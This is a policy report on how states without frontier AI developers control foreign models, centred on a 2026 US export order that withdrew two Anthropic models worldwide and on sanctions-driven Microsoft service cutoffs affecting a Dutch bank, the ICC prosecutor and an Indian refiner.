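# How much control middle powers retain over AI they cannot train themselves

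## What it means to control a model trained abroad

Governments use large AI models to translate documents, summarise files, write software and search their networks for weaknesses. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the best models for this work, and everyone else either rents access or, for some models, downloads a copy. Many of the states that rely on these models have some leverage, because they have big markets and long experience of regulating foreign firms. How much control they have, and over what, depends first on a few technical facts.

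A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can do it. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights secret and let customers use the model only through an API (application programming interface), which sends requests to computers the developer owns or rents. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time, and most are closed.

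### One request, there and back

Suppose an official in Chile's health ministry pastes a forty-page tender into a chat window and asks for a summary. The ministry has bought access to Claude, the American company Anthropic's model family, through Amazon's cloud. The ministry's software attaches a credential that identifies its account, encrypts the text and sends it to the API. In a data centre, the service checks the credential, decrypts the text and may run a filter over it. Chips that hold a copy of Claude's weights then compute the summary, a fragment of a word at a time. Another filter may check the result before the service sends it back to Santiago. A record of the exchange may be kept for as long as the contract allows.

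| Part of the chain | Who controls it | Whose law binds them |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The ministry uses it; Amazon or Anthropic can suspend it | Chile's for the ministry, American for both companies |
| Data centre and cloud | Amazon | American, and that of the country where the building stands |
| Chips | Amazon, once it has installed them | American, including export law on who may buy them |
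| Weights | Anthropic | American |
| Safeguards (trained-in refusals, filters) | Anthropic; the ministry can add instructions of its own | American, and any duties Chile sets for services sold there |
| Text of the request and answer | The ministry until it sends the text; afterwards Amazon and Anthropic too, within the contract | Chilean, American, and that of the hosting country |

If the service comes from a Chinese company, the right-hand column lists China instead of the United States. If the ministry downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own premises, the ministry appears in most of the rows, though it had no part in the training and bought the chips from someone else.

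Amazon and Anthropic have separate rows because the companies that train models mostly do not own the machines they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a data release from Epoch AI, a research group that measures the AI industry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, compete with it and resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026), which cites the company's share prospectus. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) draws on the same prospectus and describes software that Anthropic uses to spread its work over several clouds and over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A customer whose contract does not fix the location may not know which machine produced an answer.

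A developer and its government have just as much control over a model when customers buy access through a reseller. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get an export licence (permission to supply a controlled item to a foreign person) for its two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that this happened because the licence requirement applied to the model's supplier.

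### Which states are middle powers

Diplomats and scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is. For AI, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model's creation, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some say in how others deploy the model and what the developer has to demonstrate. The paper sets aside an earlier usage that reserved the term for the most advanced economies, because that would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for providers. Its twenty jurisdictions range from Peru to Japan and include the European Union. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses a looser definition that depends on ambition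 as well as position: countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it.

France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models. To decide whether these companies count as frontier developers, Schwab and colleagues use the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. According to outside estimates, neither company had trained such a model by 30 July 2026, so both countries stay in the group.

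The threshold is convenient, but it stays fixed while frontier models advance. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to cross it, in February 2025, and extrapolation suggests there would be about 30 such models at the start of 2027 and over 200 at the start of 2030. Mistral could cross it without catching up with its competitors, and France would then no longer count as a middle power, though its ministries would still depend on American models. The idea behind the threshold, that control depends on whether a country can regulate a developer where it trains its models, holds up better. France can regulate Mistral in this way but not Anthropic, so it remains a middle power with respect to the models it has to import, whatever Mistral achieves.

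### Why most states do not train their own

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper from January (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), puts their share lower, at a tenth, and counts only 32 countries with data centres built for AI.

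Control over a model depends on who owns the computers it runs on, as well as where they are. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of the machines in middle powers therefore belong to American firms.

Model development is concentrated in the same places as the chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States or China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which covers notable models and not only the top-ranked ones, counts 50 from American developers and 30 from Chinese developers in 2025.

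*The price of the frontier*, by the writer Dror Poleg, uses Epoch AI's records to chart the cost of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 that cost had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* has training costs growing 3.5-fold a year, which would mean a more than fortyfold increase over three years. The discrepancy may be partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their models or how long they trained them, so the most expensive recent runs could be missing from the chart.

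Even the higher figure would understate the cost to a state that starts with nothing. Estimates of this kind count only the cost of using the machines during the months of the training run, but such a state must first buy or rent them. A one-gigawatt AI data centre, about the size of today's largest, costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Developers also use most of their computing for experiments and for models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only a tenth of that on the final training runs for released models.

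*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts the budget of India's national AI programme at about $1.14 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or the equivalent of the Indian programme's budget about every eleven days.

Training a model is more feasible for a state that accepts being behind the frontier. Each year's progress makes the previous year's performance cheaper to match, and a latecomer can skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu found that two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over twelve months, which many governments could afford. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model, but that no state outside the two leaders is on a credible path to an independent frontier model.

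Governments' projects so far fit that conclusion. The Washington think tank CNAS tracks 184 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in 67 countries. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of the model projects train from scratch, and that all the resulting models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most of the other model projects adapt foreign open-weight models. A small model can still be good enough for a narrow job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a small model trained in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and it does this better than one of the American company Meta's models.

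Running a model costs far less than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic facility to run open-weight or licensed models for government would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting a model to a national language would cost single-digit millions. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but they explain why the practical question for a middle power is usually on what terms it can run somebody else's model.

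### Five tests of control

"Control" covers several things a state might want, and considering each separately makes it easier to see what a given arrangement provides.

- Continuity: can anyone abroad cut the service off? A tax office whose fraud checks stop on the day a foreign developer withdraws its model does not have continuity.
- Inspection: can the state examine the model? A public laboratory that tests a new model for hacking skills before its release has some inspection, and a ministry that has read the sales brochure has none.
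- Behaviour: can the state change what the model does? An education ministry can retrain downloaded weights on its own curriculum, while a customer of a closed model may have to ask the developer and wait.
- Confidentiality: who else can read the data? Hospital records fail this test if a cloud technician in another country can open them in readable form.
- Remedy: can the state enforce any of this? A regulator that can fine the developer's local subsidiary has a remedy, and one that can only write to its head office probably does not.

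A state can have one of these forms of control without the others. Suppose Chile's health ministry stores its files in a data centre in Santiago and alone holds the encryption key. Nobody abroad can read the stored files, but the ministry has no guarantee of continuity, because the model it uses to work on them belongs to Anthropic, which can withdraw it. Inspection without remedy is also common. In the countries Schwab and colleagues studied, almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on what they find. Nobody abroad can switch off an open-weight model that a state has downloaded, but if the model has a serious fault, there may be no supplier obliged to repair it.

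Location is especially easy to mistake for control. Singh and Sengupta note that a rule requiring data to stay in the country does not stop foreign companies from reaching and managing it there. Song and colleagues similarly criticise the localised clouds and compliance packages that technology firms sell as "sovereignty as a service", which can look like control but leave a country just as dependent, or more so.

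One could try to fold everything into a single score. Singh and Sengupta, both of the consultancy Accenture, do so with a weighted sum,

S = w<sub>D</sub>D + w<sub>C</sub>C + w<sub>M</sub>M + w<sub>N</sub>N,

where D stands for control of data, C for computing infrastructure, M for control over models and N for the fit with local languages and values. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the policy weights w add up to 1. They use the score to work out where a government should spend its next rupee, and for that a sum is reasonable. It is less use for judging dependence. With equal policy weights, a state close to 1 on data, computing and norms and at 0 on models scores about 0.75. (Their full formula also lets good data and computing raise M, which would push the score higher.) If that state's ministries all rely on one closed foreign model and the developer withdraws it, they have three-quarters of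 the points and no service. Strength on one test does not make up for failure on another, at least not on the day it matters, so the tests are better kept apart.

### Four instruments

Governments have four main ways to get some of this control. The first is a local hosting mandate, which requires a service to run on computers inside the country. Data localization is a narrower rule that requires certain data to stay or be processed there. The second is custody, which means that the state, or a third party it trusts, holds something the service depends on. This may be an encryption key that the cloud company does not have, the model's weights, or a copy of the weights in escrow, which the third party releases if an agreed event such as a bankruptcy occurs. The third is API-layer regulation, which puts legal duties on whoever offers a model to users in the country, wherever the developer trained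 it. The fourth is procurement terms, the promises that a state gets into its contract as a customer, such as notice before a withdrawal or access for its own testers.

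## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export law to control access to an AI model for the first time. Within hours Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide, and no contract, regulator or hosting rule outside the United States delayed the shutdown. Both models were available again in less than three weeks, but the episode is good evidence that a middle power can lose access to a model when the developer's own government intervenes.

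### Launch, shutdown and return

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered a model of this class too disruptive for the public.

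At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the two models inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models kept running, so a ministry that had started using Fable 5 could go back to an older, weaker Claude if its software allowed the switch.

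In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Anthropic described the approved Mythos 5 users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer employed by one of them could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the French government could not.

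According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day. News reports give one or the other of these dates for Fable 5's return. Anthropic was then still working with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to Glasswing's other members, including the foreign ones. By September it had replaced both models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that anyone could buy Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

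### The dispute over the flaw

The order came after researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side of the story, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. In his account, a partner that both sides trusted had shown that the flaw could yield a working cyber weapon. Officials, he says, asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when it refused.

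Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor software weaknesses. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones could identify the same weaknesses. One of these was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American licence covers. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre had examined the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

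The public record favours Anthropic's account of how serious the flaw was, although much of this evidence comes from the company itself, which wanted its product back on sale. The government has published no technical case, and *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading.

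Other governments had no way to judge the matter in June. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Washington did not consult or warn its allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries, who were using the models for the defensive work the US government wanted to protect.

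The settlement changed the model for users everywhere. With the US government's help, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so a software team in Lisbon, for example, got back a slightly more restrictive Fable 5. Anthropic also promised the government prompt notice of serious misuse, computing power for tests, and early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The promise to report misuse bears on customers' confidentiality, because developers find misuse by examining what customers do, and Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a requirement to keep customers' data for thirty days.

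### How one letter covered the whole world

American export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS usually publishes a rule that lists the controlled items, but it can also send a single company a confidential "is-informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once and requires the company to get a licence for a particular transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China.

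Lutnick's letter cited two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which is part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, China and Russia among them.

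On this basis, the letter required a licence to send or release either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, quotes the wording and reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The term covers a Canadian programmer on a work visa in Seattle, a bank in Toronto and Canada's tax agency. Christakis thinks nationality is a poor way to filter out dangerous users because the term does not cover criminals who are US citizens.

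The licence requirement covered several kinds of transfer. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026) lists them with the relevant sections of the regulations. The examples below assume that Anthropic wants to place a copy of Fable 5 in a German data centre.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending the model out of the United States | Anthropic copies the weights to Frankfurt |
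| Re-export | Sending it from one foreign country to another | The data centre's operator copies the weights from Frankfurt to Warsaw |
| In-country transfer | Passing it on within one foreign country | The operator gives the weights to a ministry in Berlin |
| Deemed export | Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States | A German employee of Anthropic works with the weights in San Francisco |
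| Deemed re-export | Releasing it abroad to a national of a third country | A Polish engineer works with the weights in Frankfurt |

American jurisdiction applies to the model wherever it is hosted, so a local hosting mandate would not have exempted a copy in Frankfurt from the order. An escrow agreement would not have exempted it either, because releasing the weights to the German government would itself be a transfer.

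A German agency that had lawfully received the weights before 12 June and ran them for its own staff might have been able to continue despite the order, because this would have involved no new transfer. But the Commerce Department also treated access to a running model as a transfer. On that view, an American cloud company that answers requests from Frankfurt needs a licence for its foreign customers, even if the weights stay where they are.

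The order did not bar Americans inside the United States from using either model, but Anthropic shut them out too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Customers who used the models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds also lost access, because the order applied to the models' supplier. They waited slightly longer than Anthropic's direct customers for Fable 5 to return, according to the article *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

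HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably because of the order. This matters for allies because, if Anthropic could reliably sort its users, it could comply with an identical order by cutting off only non-Americans.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Sending a model's weights abroad is an export in the ordinary sense, but a customer who uses Fable 5 through an API receives only text.

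BIS had long held that this kind of use is not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on the bureau's website. They say that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

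Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's probable reply, that access could slowly leak the technology itself through distillation. Distillation means sending a model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another model. The essay argues that this possibility should not make access a release of controlled technology, because the regulations do not treat ordinary software that way. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, yet showing a foreigner that version is not treated as a deemed export.

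Rozenshtein discusses another legal argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build an attack tool might be an export. This would support controls on dangerous answers. But to ban a whole model, which also does harmless work such as writing letters and summarising tenders, the government would have to show that the model's filters could not stop dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

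The order relied on a military intelligence provision that concerns a specific group of countries, but the order applied to Britain and Japan as much as to China. Mayer Brown calls this use of the provision unprecedented. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the process of public notice and interagency consultation that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology, and what criteria it would use to restore access.

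In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which put model weights on the control list and capped chip exports by country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation, and declined to enforce it. The rule applied to weights and would not have stopped an ordinary foreign customer from using a model through an API. The June 2026 order therefore went further than a rule the same administration had rejected as too burdensome. Foreign governments could not read the order until Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

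On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with staff in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on the order, so the department can rely on the same interpretation again and face the same objections.

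### What allies tried

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the shutdown lobbying the White House to exempt British citizens and companies. By Tuesday 16 June, American officials were signalling that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026). An official quoted in the New York Post's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), reposted by the blog Awesome Capital, called an exemption even for a G7 ally "completely illogical". Refusing one is coherent if the danger lies in the model, since an attacker could use a British account as easily as an Indian one, but it is less consistent with an order that did not apply to American citizens.

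The European Union also asked for an exemption, Chandler (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*. A European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

G7 leaders met in France that week. At a closed-door lunch with them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the idea but the lunch produced nothing binding. Such a coalition could in principle give its members an agreed route to trusted-partner access. British officials had been trying to negotiate that access over a weekend, after a deadline had passed.

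Britain did not get its exemption. The trusted partners of 26 June were American organisations, and British customers regained Fable 5 on 1 July along with everyone else, which made an exemption unnecessary. Anthropic's account of the settlement describes two weeks of work with the US government and companies such as Amazon, and does not mention allied governments as parties. On the test of remedy, close allies with large markets could ask for access but could not compel it, and the only lawsuit described here came from an American company.

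### What a repeat might look like

Several European politicians called the shutdown a "kill switch" that Washington had used against Europe, but Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks it was a security measure taken with the wrong legal instrument. If the press accounts are right, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users, including Americans. They had no obvious law to compel this. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Defense Production Act is mainly a tool for directing production, and no agency can recall AI software as the Food and Drug Administration can recall a medicine. Export law was available immediately, and it happens to distinguish between Americans and foreigners.

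If Christakis is right, another shutdown would begin with fear of a particular model, and allies could best prepare by agreeing on procedures for notice and shared evidence. It would also hurt American customers, whose complaints would help to end it. That pressure would be weaker if a future order spared Americans, which could happen without any hostility towards Europe. From 26 June approved American organisations had Mythos 5 while allied defenders were still waiting, and Anthropic may find it easier to separate users by nationality next time. Christakis recalls that in the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans used it freely.

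Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, agrees that Europe was not the target, and finds this more worrying. He writes that Washington cut off its allies as "mere collateral damage" of a domestic decision, without seriously considering the effect on them. An ally that did nothing to cause a shutdown cannot prevent the next one by behaving well. Leicht still thinks the best course is to negotiate access and make American companies depend on allied countries in return. But he doubts that such ties would restrain the present administration, so as a fallback he sketches a joint frontier developer led by the EU, Canada and Australia, which he roughly estimates would cost $500 billion over four years.

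Most customers lost a three-day-old model for less than three weeks and still had its predecessors, so the June episode alone would not justify that expense. Leicht's case also assumes that frontier models will become decisive for economic and military power and that American policy will stay this volatile. A government that accepts only the second assumption could reasonably spend far less, on a fallback that keeps essential services running.

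Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal authority for the order plausible, at least on its face. But the order set no standard that Anthropic could meet and followed no defined process. It also came during a feud between the company and the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A foreign ministry therefore cannot predict the next order from a model's capabilities alone, and would also have to follow its supplier's relations with the White House. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write proper rules, which would make shutdowns more predictable but would give foreign customers a say only if Congress chose to include one.

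The settlement did not remove the power. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the outcome as a truce. The firm had an interest in the matter because it represented Legion, but the terms support its description, because the department withdrew its licence requirement without giving up its claim that access is an export.

The government can also limit access without a formal order. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which officials can examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models, which DW identifies as GPT-5.6, first to a small group of trusted partners. An ally in this position keeps the access it already had but has to wait for a model that selected users elsewhere are already running. It has no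 order to challenge in court and no public decision from which to seek an exemption.

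## Foreign software and sanctions: Amsterdam Trade Bank, the ICC and Nayara Energy

The June 2026 order restricted a product. A government can also interrupt a service to a foreign customer by putting that customer on a sanctions list, which forbids people and companies under the government's jurisdiction to deal with them. After such listings, a Dutch bank and an Indian oil refiner lost their Microsoft services, and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) reportedly lost his email. Two of the disputes reached a court. None of the three lost an AI model, but governments buy many of their AI models through the same few cloud companies.

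### A solvent bank without software

Amsterdam Trade Bank (ATB) had held a Dutch banking licence since 1994 and had about 23,000 account holders, most of them in the Netherlands and the rest mainly in Germany. Russia's Alfa-Bank owned about 78 percent of it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU sanctioned several of Alfa-Bank's owners but not Alfa-Bank or ATB. EU law therefore allowed ATB to keep operating as long as those owners received no money from it and had no influence over it. In answers to parliament published in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), the Dutch finance minister confirmed that ATB had taken the necessary steps to meet these conditions.

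Britain sanctioned Alfa-Bank on 24 March, and the United States sanctioned both banks on 6 April. Each government allowed about thirty days to wind up existing business. Microsoft took ATB's systems offline around 14 April, eight days before the bankruptcy, according to the law firm VBK's *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*.

GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*, which draws on the bankruptcy trustees' first report, says that Amazon also gave notice that it would end ATB's cloud storage, and that another company withdrew the software that connected the bank to the euro payments network. Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked ATB's accounts. An attempt to sell ATB failed on the evening of 21 April, and the next day the bank asked a court to declare it bankrupt.

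The bank still had enough assets to repay its savers. The Dutch deposit guarantee fund paid out about €670 million and had recovered all of it from ATB's assets by January 2024, according to a factsheet from the Dutch central bank (DNB), *Payout Dutch Deposit Guarantee Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022* (2024). The finance minister named the loss of operational control, including control of IT systems, as the main cause of the failure. Microsoft was only part of this, since even a bank with working email is in serious trouble if other banks refuse to pay it. On the day of the bankruptcy, DNB wrote to the minister in its *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022) that ATB saw no chance of quickly finding other suppliers both able and willing to take over.

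The trustees then needed the bank's records, many of which were in Microsoft's cloud. They set up a foundation outside the sanctioned group so that suppliers could deal with it without risking a sanctions violation. Microsoft called this an obvious attempt to evade the sanctions and told the trustees to ask the American and European authorities for an exemption. The trustees' lawyer said that would take at least half a year. Amazon accepted the foundation and agreed to release 44 terabytes of data, the Dutch trade magazine Computable reported.

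On 3 May an Amsterdam judge ordered Microsoft to give the trustees access within 48 hours and to delete nothing. The penalty for disobeying was €10 million a day, up to €100 million. Two days later one of the trustees said they had almost reached an agreement with Microsoft and that he did not expect a fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Close to Deal on Amsterdam Trade Bank Files* (2022).

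### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the ICC's prosecutor. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reports that Microsoft also said the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton.

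Microsoft's denial is about the court as a customer, and the AP report was about one user, so much of both accounts can be true, but they conflict over who disconnected him. The court could have done it, because a customer's own administrators can switch individual accounts on and off, as a Microsoft vice-president explained to British MPs in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). If the court did it, the case is not evidence that Microsoft will shut down a customer remotely. Either way, American sanctions ended one official's use of software chosen by his employer, an international court in The Hague.

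By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven of the ICC's judges and prosecutors but not the court itself. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar quoted in JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026), says that the prosecutor's office slowed down in the first few months but that investigations continued. The AP headline saying that the sanctions had halted the court's work was therefore an exaggeration. Thorne expects that sanctions on the whole court, which the Trump administration reportedly considered in September 2025, would halt its work.

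The court has started to prepare in case Microsoft has to stop serving it. Staff backed up evidence, and on 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it was switching from Microsoft Office to openDesk, an open-source office suite developed by a company the German government owns. In 2026 the court was still using Microsoft products, and Thorne did not know how far the switch had progressed.

### An American company and a European list

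Nayara Energy owns about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and more than 6,750 petrol stations. Russia's Rosneft holds 49.13 percent of its shares. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and by 28 July Microsoft had suspended its services. Staff lost access to Outlook, Teams and the data they kept in Microsoft's cloud. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Nayara's Digital Tool Access After EU Sanctions*, Microsoft cut them off without warning, although Nayara had paid for its licences. Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for email during the suspension.

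Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law, asking for an interim injunction to restore the services. It called the suspension Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and argued that the sanctions were not binding in India or the United States. The court issued a notice to Microsoft on Monday 28 July, and Microsoft restored all the services before the hearing on Wednesday. Some press reports date the suspension to that Monday, which would mean the outage lasted two days, but it may have begun earlier, since Nayara needed time to prepare its case.

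Microsoft said that it was committed to its customers in India and was in discussions with the EU. Nayara withdrew its petition once it had its services back, with permission to return to court if the problem recurred, as Informist's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea in HC after Microsoft restores critical svcs* (2025) reported the same day. The court therefore never decided whether EU sanctions could justify a suspension in India, although the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reports Nayara's claim that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour. The refinery still had to cut production because it was running out of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

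Microsoft is an American company, but it had reason to worry about EU sanctions. They bind companies incorporated in the EU and cover business done there, and Microsoft has a large Irish subsidiary, the same one that the Amsterdam judge had ordered to open ATB's records. A government that buys from a multinational supplier is therefore exposed to sanctions by every jurisdiction where that supplier has much to lose. This also gives a middle power with a big market some influence over foreign suppliers. The EU hosts no company of Microsoft's size, yet its decision was enough to interrupt an American service in India.

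### Why suppliers stop early

A supplier over-complies when it cuts off more service than the law requires, or cuts it off sooner. This can be rational. Under the American sanctions on ICC officials, a company that serves a listed person risks a criminal fine of $1 million, and the people responsible risk up to twenty years in prison.

Suppose a customer pays $40,000 a year for office software. One more month of service brings the supplier about $3,300. If that month carries a one-in-300 chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine roughly equals the revenue, even without counting legal fees or the risk of prison. The supplier will therefore leave as soon as there is any doubt about what the law allows, so the law's exact wording hardly matters. If the law would have allowed the supplier to stay, the customer suffers most of the harm from its decision to leave.

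The evidence for over-compliance is strongest at ATB. On the day of the listing, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued *General License No. 23* (2022), which allowed dealings with Alfa-Bank's majority-owned subsidiaries until 6 May if they were "ordinarily incident and necessary" to winding them down. Microsoft left about three weeks before that date. Its lawyers could have doubted whether a bank's everyday email met that description, especially while the bank was looking for a buyer. But Amazon faced the same American sanctions and chose to give notice and cooperate with the trustees.

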